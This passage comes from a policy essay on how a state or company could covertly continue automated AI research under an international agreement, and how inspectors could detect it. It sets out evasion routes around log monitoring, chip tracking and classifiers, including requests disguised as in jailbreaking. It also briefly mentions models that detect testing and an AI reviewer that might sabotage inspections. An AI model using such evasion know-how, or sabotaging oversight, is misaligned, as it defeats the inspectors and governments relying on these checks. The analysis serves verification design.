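| Planning 10%, coding 30%, experiments 60% | 1.6 | 1.2 | 38% |

The speed at which agents produce plans hardly matters. Once planning takes a fifth of its former time, there is little left to save.

AI can't speed up a project much when experiments take up most of the time, so an evader loses less by coding by hand and keeps a larger share of the smaller gain. If experiments are quick, AI can make a project more than eight times as fast, but an evader who relies on people gives up nearly all of that speedup.

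When the reasoning is done offline, whether any speedup survives depends on how fast the experiments run. The evader becomes slower than unaided people with a full cluster once its experiments take about 2.6 times as long as theirs. Beyond 3.3 times, no offline model, however capable, could catch up, because the experiments alone would take longer than the unaided people's whole project.

The factor of four in the example is a guess, and the true factor depends on the kind of research. If the laboratory runs each test on eight chips, an evader with eight unlogged chips can run each test just as fast, but only one at a time. If the laboratory's experiments are as large as the recent ones in Barnett's catalog, which would typically keep sixteen H100s busy for six months, a factor of four would greatly understate the slowdown. A designer who wants a single way to limit the speed of offline research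 should therefore consider the number of unmonitored chips before the quality of the models that run on them.

### What the sum leaves out

Researchers write the next program while the last one trains, and a team with several projects always has something to do. Amdahl's law leaves out this overlap because it treats the steps as running one at a time. If planning and coding overlapped completely with experiments, the project would take as long as the slower of the two. People without AI would need 0.70 units of time, full automation would need 0.30 and human execution would need 0.337. The speed-ups would then be 2.3 for full automation and 2.1 for human execution, and the evader would retain about 81% instead of 26%. Offline reasoning with fast experiments would retain everything, because the machine would finish reasoning before the chips finished the experiments.

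Complete overlap is unrealistic, since the result of one experiment often determines the next one. But the 26% and 81% figures use the same invented speeds and differ only in the schedule. A patient evader who runs many independent experiments in parallel loses much less speed than the simple sum suggests.

The formula also treats the number of experiments as fixed, but a planner with good judgment can skip uninformative ones. If agents chose well enough to make half the experiments unnecessary, full automation would give a speed-up of 6.1 and human execution would give 2.1. Human execution would benefit too because the choice of experiments fits on a page and people can follow it. The retained share would fall from 26% to 21% even though the evader would move faster than before, so a designer who watched only that share would be misled. Agents don't have such judgment yet, at least on the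 two open-ended questions that Kirgis and colleagues gave them.

#### Evidence from ordinary software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found the sort of bottleneck that Amdahl's law predicts. AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. These figures fit the law if coding was originally about 36% of the work behind a release and AI sped up nothing else. This is only a consistency check, because the 180% is the top of a range and measures activity rather than speed.

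Some of the extra code may also be worth little. A short research update in METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would decline to merge roughly half of recent agents' changes that passed the automatic tests on a well-known benchmark.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, draws a more optimistic conclusion from Anthropic's figures. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says this "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity. Kwa still argues that the increase implies coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's total output. He assumes that a line of code is as good as it used to be, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him.

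Amdahl's law gives a smaller gain on the example's numbers. Making coding and analysis eight times as fast, with nothing else changed, yields an overall speed-up of 1.8, and the limit is 2. Kwa's answer can be higher because people shift toward approaches that need more code and less of everything else when code takes less time to write. A reader's comment under Kwa's post describes the opposite case, in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If each took half the time at first, even instant coding could only double the output and the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise in the amount of code therefore means either that the proportions aren't fixed or that much of the new code contributes little. Another comment supports the second explanation, saying that a team can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

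If AI-assisted teams have moved toward code-heavy methods, an evader whose team goes back to writing code by hand would lose time to typing. The team would also have to return to older ways of doing research, in which people wrote a program only when it was worth the effort.

### Can labor replace chips?

The deepest disagreement about automated research is over whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. An evader with plenty of reasoning but only a few chips depends on that being possible.

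Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. When the price of researchers rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power, companies raise their ratio of computing power to researchers by σ percent. A large σ means that one can easily replace the other. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough extra labor can keep raising output with a fixed number of chips. Below 1, they are complements, and a fixed number of chips eventually stops progress from getting any faster.

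Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from data on four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Their first specification counts all research compute alike and gives σ = 2.58, so labor and compute look like strong substitutes. Their second assumes that only the number of experiments near the size of the leading models matters, and those experiments have become much more expensive. It gives σ = −0.10. The true elasticity can't be negative, so the estimate is best read as roughly zero, which would mean that labor can't replace compute at all.

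A standard production function shows how much hangs on the choice. Let L be research labor from people and AI, let E be the compute for experiments, set both to 1 at the start, and give them equal weight:

output = (½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If compute is cut to a hundredth and labor is unchanged, output falls to about 35% of its former level with σ = 2.58, and to 1% with σ close to zero. The equal weights are illustrative, but no reasonable weights would bring the two results close together. An evader on a small cluster would still make progress, though slowly, under the first estimate, but would practically stop under the second.

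Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who include both Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They doubt that anyone knows the right form of the function, because it depends on how much extra intelligence helps research and on how AI researchers differ from human ones. They also note that the companies don't publish how much inference they use for their own research, and they ask for better data, including compute spending on experiments by field and over time.

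Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, argued in 2025 against treating compute as a hard limit. He reasoned that as algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments at a given level of capability. Abundant, skilled AI labor could also design more informative experiments, or pursue improvements that need few experiments, such as better tools around a model. He cautioned against applying estimates from other industries, because nobody has observed anything like a thousandfold increase in research labor there.

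These arguments all favor an evader somewhat, but not equally. An evader who relies on people to carry out plans lacks the abundant labor needed to substitute for chips on the scale Davidson has in mind. An evader with many offline machines has more labor, but of lower quality. The argument about efficient algorithms applies to both, because anyone who knows a better method can use it on a small cluster. Whitfill and Wu's second specification also matters less for someone who only wants to improve small models, since that person doesn't need to run experiments near the frontier.

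OpenAI's use of compute in 2024 is some evidence for the pessimistic view. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of the compute it used for research and development that year went into final training runs, and the other 90% went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If OpenAI could easily have replaced those experiments with skilled people, it would presumably have bought fewer chips. But it may also have relied on chips because they were easier to get than skilled people.

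### The gap as agents become independent

Most of the speed-up at Anthropic today comes from AI that assists researchers. In the worked example, AI would have to make planning, coding and analysis each 3.5 times as fast to double the overall speed. If an evader kept that gain for planning but had people do the coding and analysis at 1.5 times the original speed, its overall speed-up would be about 1.4. It would keep 45% of the added speed, compared with 26% if agents worked alone.

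| Stage | Logged laboratory | Human execution | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assists people | 2.0 | 1.4 | 45% |
| Agents do the planning, coding and analysis | 3.2 | 1.6 | 26% |
| Agents also make half the experiments unnecessary | 6.1 | 2.1 | 21% |

Human execution becomes a worse substitute for agents as they improve. The evader's own pace rises, but the share of the speed that survives falls, because the evader has to put back people whom an automated laboratory has removed and an assisted one still employs.

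At the middle row's speeds, the logged laboratory does in each calendar year what would have taken 3.2 years at the old pace, and the evader does what would have taken 1.6. If neither pace changes, after three calendar years the evader will be behind by almost five years of progress at the old pace.

The pace might change, because better AI can help build still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would become strong enough to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They multiply three elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The three measure how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve. If their product exceeds 1, progress accelerates by itself.

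They measure capability in points on Epoch's index and calculate that the loop sustains itself if one more point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. That is below the threshold but has been rising, and they stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would constrain Anthropic within a year, but warned that its view had changed several times during the assessment.

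Cunningham and colleagues also show why such an acceleration might be only a spurt. Suppose that a task needs two processes whose costs add up, and AI improves only one of them. Total efficiency A then depends on the two separate efficiencies as follows:

1/A = 1/A(1) + 1/A(2)

However far A(2) rises, A can't exceed A(1). This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the efficiency of algorithms instead of a researcher's time.

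An evader that relies on people to carry out the steps reaches the same limit much sooner. In the worked example, agents that planned infinitely fast would raise its speed-up only from 1.57 to 1.58. Better agents would therefore add almost nothing to its research effort, so the second of the three quantities would be close to zero. The evader could keep making progress at a steady rate, but it could hardly start a self-sustaining acceleration unless better plans also reduced the coding or experiments that people have to do.

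With offline reasoning, the evader's AI does the work itself, so the speed retained depends on how much a weaker model reduces research productivity. The best small model for which there is a comparable score trailed the frontier by about 11 months, or some 13 points at the recent rate of progress. If each point changes research productivity by 9%, the small model gives roughly a third as much help as a frontier model (1.09^13 ≈ 3.1).

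The small model's speed-up is about a third of the best models', so how useful it is depends on how much they help. If the best models make planning and coding 3.5 times as fast, as the example needs for a total speed-up of two, the small model makes them 1.1 times as fast, and the evader keeps about 10% of the overall gain even with a full cluster. If the best models make people 12 times as fast, as Anthropic's staff believe, the small one makes them 3.9 times as fast, and the evader keeps about 60%. The 9% comes from reported gains among engineers, and nobody has shown that it holds for models of such different sizes, so the 10% and 60% are not forecasts. But they suggest that offline reasoning could become a better substitute as AI improves, if the evader can keep getting newer small models, while human execution becomes a worse one.

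## What traces does the evasion leave, and how could an agreement respond?

An evader who keeps some of the speed of automated research must also hide the work. How hard this is depends on the route, because logged plans, unlogged laptops and large training runs leave different kinds of evidence.

### What an inspector could see

In case A, inspectors already hold part of the evidence, because the log contains the agents' plans. They could compare the experiments the agents proposed with the jobs the declared chips ran. One plan without a matching job proves little, since researchers drop many ideas, but a series of them is harder to explain. If a later plan starts from a measurement that no declared machine made, someone probably made it elsewhere. Inspectors could also ask why the company wanted the plans, since a company that is only allowed to serve existing models has little reason to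 request plans for ten tests of a new optimizer.

Case B leaves nothing in the log and very little outside it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the outward signs of a data center fade as it shrinks. The last row of the table extends the paper's ratio of about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent to the draft agreement's threshold.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centers at least this large |
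|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| 16 | 16 kW | Nothing distinctive | No estimate |

A program that searches satellite images for data centers found every one above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Electricity records don't help much either, because a steady load of 0.1 MW looks like that of millions of mid-sized commercial customers, and a laptop draws less power than a kettle.

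Chip records are more useful, but they have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace all but about a million of the rest. A million chips would fill 62,500 racks of sixteen. Most presumably have ordinary owners, but the records could still miss a hidden rack. Their analysis also leaves out gaming cards.

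The evidence in case B consists mainly of people, devices and written records. Scher points out that research is difficult and that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and results, which often creates a paper trail. The machine may contain the model, the code it wrote and the results of the experiments. Searching the right laptop would probably reveal a lot, but it is hard to know which laptop to search.

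Scher suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further. Its members can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and that state cannot refuse, though no member has ever made such a demand.

In case C, the evidence is the new method. When a company develops a method lawfully, it accumulates notes, failed runs and earlier versions, so a method that first appears fully formed in a monitored training run, without that history, needs an explanation. If the work began as case A, inspectors can also search old logs for the plan, and knowing what it led to may help them recognize requests that looked harmless two years earlier.

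### Searching the logs

Inspectors could search for restricted plans with the automatic classifiers that Scher proposes, but there might be too many flags to check. Suppose a company's models handle a million sessions a day and ten of them concern restricted research. A classifier that flags 99% of restricted sessions and 0.1% of permitted ones would produce about 1,010 flags a day, of which about ten would be correct. At ten minutes per flag, checking them would take 21 full-time inspectors.

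A government could afford that, but the classifier would do worse against people who disguise their requests. Scher compares this to jailbreaking, in which users trick a model or its filters into allowing something forbidden.

An evader needs many plans, and each gives inspectors another chance to detect the evasion. If inspectors had an independent 5% chance of recognizing each plan, they would have a 40% chance of catching at least one of ten and a 99% chance of catching at least one of a hundred. But the chances aren't independent, which makes detection less likely than this. A disguise that gets past the classifier once will probably get past it again until someone improves the classifier. Inspectors should therefore run each improved version over old records as well as new ones.

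The classifier has no access to the reasoning of a model on an unmonitored machine. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say more generally in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that monitoring inference is hard because inspectors have to know about all of it. They suggest strong security to keep a model's weights (its parameters) inside a data center, so that inspectors only have to watch that building. This wouldn't help with models that anyone can already download.

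### Watching the laboratory

An established developer that chose case A would need its own staff to take plans out of the building and implement them. Several of Scher's mechanisms would make that harder.

Resident auditors would work full-time inside selected companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor in an AI company could ask why a team had requested certain plans, or why its members' recorded work didn't fill their hours. But auditors can't follow people home, and research looks much less distinctive than operating a reactor.

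Monitoring software on work devices, overseen by outside inspectors, would record what staff open, copy and send. It could catch someone copying a program to an unlogged machine but would miss a photograph taken on a personal phone. Controlled workplaces address this by requiring staff to work in secured rooms without personal devices, as people who handle classified information do.

Even so, people can remember an idea when they leave, such as which experiment to run next. Controls on devices and rooms therefore work best against the transfers that save the most labor, such as finished programs. An evader limited to remembered advice might save no coding time, and losing that saving lowered the retained share from 26% to 11% in the earlier worked example.

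AI-assisted code review would screen a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report to inspectors only whether something appeared to break the rules. It could catch illicit work that staff bring back into the company's systems, but not code that stays on an unlogged workstation. Scher also notes that inspectors need proof that every required review took place, that nobody can fool the reviewing AI, and that the AI isn't sabotaging the process.

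All four measures apply to organizations that have declared themselves. An obvious way around inspections of AI developers is to do the work in an organization that hasn't registered as one, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes.

### Checking methods at the point of scaling up

Inspectors can review training for novel methods without finding the secret work. Scher's version would require every algorithm in the submitted code to be either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI, and an automated reviewer could check this. Inspectors have far fewer places to watch, because few places can train a frontier model, while a small experiment can take place almost anywhere.

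This review is stronger because small experiments are unreliable. In the earlier illustration, small tests passed 212 ideas, of which only 16 would help at scale. An evader would need larger tests to identify those 16. If those tests need a monitored cluster, the evader has to get about 13 unfamiliar methods past the reviewers for every one that works.

The review would miss some kinds of progress. A reviewer can recognize a new optimizer, but a better learning rate looks like routine tuning. The improvements Karpathy's agent found would probably have passed as bug fixes. Improving the training data may not change the code. Scher treats data as a separate problem and says methods to verify what data a model was trained on aren't ready for use. Improvements to the tools around a model require no training run. The list of known methods would also need a fixed cut-off date, because otherwise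 anyone could make an illegal discovery legal by publishing it.

Outside evaluations could help catch evasion that other checks miss. If a new model performs much better than expected from its declared computation and methods, a hidden method may be responsible. But researchers can't yet predict a model's abilities well from what went into it, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Scher concludes that unexpectedly strong performance could justify further investigation but couldn't prove a violation.

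None of this works if the large run is hidden too. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could find most unconcealed facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that smaller ones would be much harder to detect. They can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. At 40% utilization, 1,000 H100s would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, and 10,000 would reach it in three days. A run of 10^26 FLOP, at the top of the range for frontier models in 2025, would take 10,000 H100s more than nine months.

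The review is therefore only as reliable as the control of chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centers, partly because few companies make chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if every new chip is successfully tracked, investigators only have to search for those that were already missing when the agreement began.

### Limiting what the models can do

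An agreement could also try to keep logged agents from writing useful plans for restricted research. Scher describes a list of approved models and would allow monitored chips to run only those. His example of a rule for approving new models limits code to 5% of the training data and requires the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research.

This would weaken case A at its source, but it is hard to do reliably. Nobody can yet set an upper bound on what a model can do, and techniques for removing a skill or training a model to refuse are not robust. In case B, limits would affect only future models. Scher also doubts that corporate security would keep a model's weights from a well-resourced state.

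The seven mechanisms impose very different costs. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

| Mechanism | Cases it reaches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of inference content | A | Private conversations and company secrets pass through a filter |
| Review of training for novel methods | C | Developers disclose their code, and lawful new methods have to wait |
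| AI-assisted code review | C, and A if the code returns to the company | False alarms delay ordinary work |
| Resident auditors | A | Outsiders, perhaps from a rival country, learn trade secrets |
| Monitoring of staff devices | A | Staff lose privacy at work |
| Controlled workplaces | A | Remote work ends, and hiring becomes harder |
| Limits on models that can do AI research | A, and B for future models | Everyone gets weaker coding assistants |

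Automation can reduce some of these burdens. A classifier or code reviewer can examine everything and show people only the suspicious parts. Scher also notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

### How many people can keep a secret?

Human execution replaces agents with people, and any of them might reveal the project. Let q be the chance that one person exposes it in a given year. If each person's chance is independent of the others', the chance of at least one leak is

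P = 1 − (1 − q)^(people × years)

For 200 people over three years, the exponent is 600. The chance of a leak is about 45% if q is 0.1%, and about 0.24% if q is 4 in a million.

The lower value of q is close to an estimate in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016). Grimes studied three secrets that insiders eventually exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and flawed forensic work at the FBI. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, then calculated a rate from how long the secret had lasted and how many people were involved. The rates were 4.09 in a million for PRISM, 4.20 in a million for Tuskegee and 2.45 in 10,000 for the FBI. The table applies the lowest and highest of these, and two invented rates, to a three-year project.

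| People | q = 4 in a million | q = 2.45 in 10,000 | q = 0.1% | q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02% | 1.5% | 6% | 45% |
| 200 | 0.24% | 14% | 45% | 99.8% |
| 2,000 | 2.4% | 77% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

Grimes meant his figures as lower bounds. For PRISM, he counted the agency's entire staff of 30,000 as people who knew. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) objects that the true number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. The estimated chance of a leak depends heavily on this number. If 300 people knew, Grimes's method gives a q of about 4 in 10,000, and the 200-person project has a 22% chance of a leak. If 30 knew, the chance is 91%.

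The sample is also biased in the other direction because, as Robbins notes, it can't include secrets that never came out. The three cases may therefore make people look less discreet than they are. The sample also contains no groups of ten or twenty people, the size an offline project might have.

Grimes's paper also contained a mathematical error. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that when the number of conspirators changed over time, the model implied that an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes (2016) fixed the equation in *Correction*. The error doesn't affect the three estimates, which assume a constant number of people. His formula for a constant number still differs slightly from the simpler one here, and gives 42% instead of 45% for 200 people with a q of 0.1%.

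The deeper problem is that q depends on the circumstances. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes an argument by the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" when its members have little to lose and much to gain by exposing it. An agreement can change both. The American program for reporting securities fraud pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, and Scher reports that it has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

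Money may not be the main motive, however. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that at least 87% of the whistleblowers in its sample acted for apparently moral reasons, often alongside other motives. Only 13% reported anonymously, and 13% received death threats. The sample came from lists of notable cases, so it doesn't cover people who stayed silent. Still, the finding suggests that q would depend heavily on whether the staff thought the research was wrong. A public declaration by national leaders that such work is a serious offense, even under orders, might therefore matter as much as a reward.

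A state could respond by recruiting only people who believe in the project. Wasil and colleagues warn that it could also stop them from contacting inspectors. They suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person, so that staff don't have to make the first contact. But inspectors can interview only people they know about. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX*, part of a draft treaty, would extend interviews to anyone who used to work on restricted topics, and would let inspectors monitor those researchers' employment and whereabouts. This would mean monitoring people who may have done nothing wrong. The article's notes cite David Luan, who headed Amazon's research lab for artificial general intelligence and estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget. Inspectors could keep track of 150 people, but would find it hard to track the tens of thousands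 in Scher's broader estimate.

Slow research also gives a secret more time to leak. In the earlier example, human execution took twice as long as full automation to finish the same project. If the 200 people could do three years' work in half the time, the chance of a leak with a q of 0.1% would fall from 45% to 26%. Offline reasoning also lowers this risk because it needs fewer people. With 20 people, the chance of a leak over three years is 6%. An evader who moves from logged agents to laptops thus accepts weaker models so that fewer people know the secret.

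None of this yields a forecast, because nobody knows q for secret AI research. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, even the team behind one detailed model of covert AI projects had differing intuitions and remains substantially uncertain.

### A lower monitoring threshold

The draft agreement's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is already strict. Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison limit computing speed to the equivalent of about 100 and 1,000 H100s. Lowering the threshold further would restrict what people could do openly. Experiments totaling 10^23 FLOP take six months on 16 H100s and almost eight years on one.

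Lowering the threshold would do little to help inspectors find a hidden rack, because it wouldn't change how the rack looks from outside, but it would help once they found one. Under the current draft, possessing eight undeclared H100s is legal, so an inspector who finds them still has to show what they were for. With a threshold below eight, possession alone would be a violation.

The drawbacks grow quickly once the threshold is low enough to cover ordinary computers. The gaming card in the earlier examples is about a quarter as fast as an H100, so a threshold of one H100-equivalent would cover a workstation with a few such cards, and a threshold of one quarter would cover individual gamers' computers. Suppose 50 million computers were above the threshold and 500 of them were doing restricted research. A check that wrongly flagged one innocent owner in 1,000 would accuse about 50,000 innocent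 people to find at most 500 violators. These numbers are invented, but any search for a rare offense among millions of machines has the same problem.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) describe the choice similarly in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report. Exempting weaker hardware would leave a significant share of AI work ungoverned, at least at first, but would make an agreement much easier to implement. They warn that the most powerful gaming cards are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips, so an agreement might have to govern those cards or limit their AI abilities in the hardware. They also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that many small data centers will be able to train a large model together, which would require inspectors to cover small sites too.

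They are less optimistic about mobile devices. They expect that states could, with five years of serious effort, verify compliance with rules for computation in data centers. Even then, they expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons, because the weapons move around and their owners want to keep them secret. An ordinary laptop is less sensitive than a weapon but just as mobile, and a laptop in a military research office is both mobile and secret.

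Limits built into hardware have a partial precedent. Wasil and colleagues cite gaming cards that Nvidia designed to detect when someone was using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Similar cards might detect AI training. But owners might modify the controlling software, and cards already in people's homes would have no such limit. A card that blocked AI training would also be useless to students and scientists who do permitted work on cheap machines.

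An agreement could instead apply a lower threshold only to people and organizations it already classes as high-risk, whose work devices Scher proposes monitoring anyway. He estimates that this group might include tens of thousands of people. The lower threshold would cover an established developer's staff if they ran experiments at home, but not a researcher who had not been identified as high-risk.

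## Does the loss of speed make the evasion unattractive?

A laptop that nobody is watching leaves few traces, so the fear of discovery may not be enough to stop an evader. The evader also has to decide whether slow research is worth any risk at all. Let d be the chance that inspectors or rivals detect the cheating, B the benefit if they don't, and P the penalty if they do. The penalty includes sanctions, prison sentences and the loss of whatever the agreement gave the cheater. Cheating pays when

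(1 − d) × B > d × P

If the penalty is three times the benefit, cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of detection is below 25%. If the evader works at a quarter of the pace and gets a quarter of the benefit, the same penalty is twelve times the benefit, and cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of detection is below about 8%.

A quarter of the pace of full automation is a reasonable figure for illustration. In the earlier worked example, offline reasoning with slow experiments went at 0.70 times the pace of unaided people and full automation at 3.2 times, a ratio of 22%. Below, "the normal pace" means the pace of frontier developers just before the agreement, and "a year of progress" means what they achieved in a year at that pace.

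### Slow research takes longer to pay off

Slowness also gives inspectors more time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that secret research has no strategic use until it amounts to one year of progress, and that the evader has a 10% chance of being caught each year.

| Evader's pace | Years needed | Chance of detection before then | Largest penalty at which cheating pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 10% | 9 times the benefit |
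| Half | 2 | 19% | 4.3 times |
| Quarter | 4 | 34% | 1.9 times |
| Tenth | 10 | 65% | 0.5 times |

Deterring an evader who works at normal pace requires a penalty more than nine times the benefit, but at a tenth of that pace a penalty of about half the benefit is enough. This is the best argument that the loss of speed protects an agreement, since the evader would accept years of legal and political risk for a gain that its rivals might stop before it matters.

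The argument depends on the annual risk of detection staying constant as the pace falls, but the risk may fall too. Offline machines are slow partly because they are small, which also makes them hard to find. If the annual risk fell from 10% to 2.5% along with the pace, the chance of detection over the four years would again be about 10%, and the slower pace would only delay the evader.

### Inspection games

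The condition treats d as given, but inspectors and evaders choose their actions with each other in mind. Game theorists have studied this since the early 1960s, when Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) modeled an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events. In the classic version, the inspector has m inspections to spread over n periods. The evader can count the inspections and may commit one violation. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period.

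Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general solution. If an undetected violation is worth 1 to the violator and a detected one costs b, the violator's expected gain is

C(n−1, m) / [ C(n,0)·b^m + C(n,1)·b^(m−1) + ... + C(n,m) ]

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. With three inspections in twelve months and b = 1, the expected gain is 165/299, or 0.55. A penalty ten times the reward (b = 10) cuts it to 165/3,080, or 0.05. No finite penalty brings it to zero, because the violator can always hope that the inspector will use up the three visits early. With b = 1, the inspector should therefore visit in the first month with a probability of only 22%, slightly less than the 25% that would spread the visits evenly.

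Von Stengel also lets the violator cheat repeatedly and keep the reward from each success, even if an inspector catches a later attempt. This describes research better than Dresher's single violation, because a violator caught running one experiment still knows the results of earlier ones. In the same example with b = 1, a party willing to cheat up to nine times can expect to gain 1.66, three times as much as before.

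Inspectors do better if they can announce a strategy in advance and be bound by it, which *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) calls "leadership". Von Stengel shows that when the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. Under an agreement, inspectors could therefore publish how often they will visit but choose the dates at random. They would also need to make sure nobody can tell when the year's last visit is over.

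These results apply fairly well to a declared laboratory but badly to small offline systems, because an inspector who comes on the right day still finds nothing if the system is in a different house. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) uses a more realistic model, in which inspectors can miss violations and raise false alarms, which hurt both sides. It also adds a critical time within which inspectors have to detect a violation for the agreement to achieve its purpose.

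### Detection in time

The critical time comes from nuclear safeguards, the inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. The agency's standard agreement defines the goal as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". According to Cochran (2005), *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency bases how quickly inspectors should notice a loss on its estimate of how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into bomb components. Plutonium metal takes 7 to 10 days, and the detection goal is one month. Low-enriched uranium takes 3 to 12 months, and the goal is one year.

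Cochran points out that a month is longer than the conversion time for plutonium metal but too short for diplomacy to work. The IAEA's staff would barely have time to write their report. Roberts finds little evidence in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the agency has ever prevented a diversion in time.

For AI research, the comparable period runs from the first forbidden experiment to a model that benefits from it. At a quarter of normal pace, this could take years, so an inspectorate that missed the evasion in its first year would have more chances to detect it. Rivals would also have time to respond. Scher and colleagues list sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the project. Choussat and Khoja suggest export controls and cyberattacks on training runs. Not all of these would hurt an evader that uses laptops it already owns and keeps them offline. But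 rivals could also resume their own research. If the evader was a year ahead and still confined to small machines, rivals working at normal pace would catch up in 16 months.

That comparison favors the agreement only while the evader has no large cluster. The IAEA's conversion times assume that a state has already built and tested every part of a bomb except the nuclear material. A party with a store of secret methods would be in a similar position, with the code written and only the training left to do. If its government seized 100,000 declared H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization would take 29 days. Nuclear experts call the open takeover of an inspected plant "breakout". Inspectors would notice it immediately, but a month is the interval Cochran considers too short.

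Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that if an AI agreement's regime detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model, it has produced "information, not a warning". He recommends attestation during training, with a quick way to challenge suspicious results and penalties agreed in advance.

### Pace relative to rivals

So far the slow route looks poor because it gives up most of the speed of automated research. But an evader competes with other parties to the agreement, and if they obey it, they aren't automating anything. The lead that an evader builds up is

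lead = (evader's pace − rivals' pace) × years

If rivals have stopped completely, a cheater working at a quarter of the normal pace gains a six-month lead in two years and a one-year lead in four. Scher and colleagues think the United States could pause on its own for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so cheating this slowly could plausibly produce a lead as large as the one governments were competing over in 2025.

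The lead is worth less if the agreement only slows research. Suppose everyone may lawfully continue at half the normal pace, and the evader secretly adds a quarter of the normal pace. After four years, its rivals have made two years of progress and the evader has made at most three. Its advantage is probably smaller than that, since lawful researchers will rediscover some of its secret findings and publish them. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman (2019) observe in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a limit of a hundred nuclear warheads needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden warheads matter less when everyone has some.

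Cheating can still be worthwhile when rivals cheat at the same pace, even though nobody gains a lead and everybody runs the risk. It can keep a party from falling a year behind if its rivals cheat, or put it a year ahead if they comply. If those two outcomes are worth the same to the party, its beliefs about its rivals don't change the benefit of cheating. If it fears being behind more than it values being ahead, as governments often do, suspicion makes cheating more attractive. Suspicion also reduces the penalty, because a party has less to lose by breaking an agreement that everyone else is breaking.

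The value of a lead matters more than any of this, and nobody knows how large that value is. Daley thinks that the United States and China could agree to warn each other about large training runs if neither expects a temporary lead to become permanent. If a large enough lead gave a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader would have no reason to take part. B in the cheating condition would then be so large that a 25% or even a 90% chance of detection might not deter anyone. A slow route would still be a poor way to gain such an advantage during a short agreement, but it might be good enough during a long one.

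### How long the agreement lasts

Scher and colleagues expect their agreement might have to last for decades. A longer agreement lets the evader make more progress but gives others more chances to catch it. Which effect is stronger depends on what happens to the ideas after detection.

Suppose again that the evader works at a quarter of normal pace and has a 10% chance of being detected each year. If detection wipes out everything it has gained, cheating for one year is worthwhile as long as the penalty is equivalent to less than 2.25 years of progress. If it cheats throughout a 20-year agreement, the chance of detection is 88% and the limit falls to 0.7 years of progress, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter it.

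If the evader keeps what it learned in earlier years, it faces the same decision every year:

(1 − annual risk) × annual progress > annual risk × penalty

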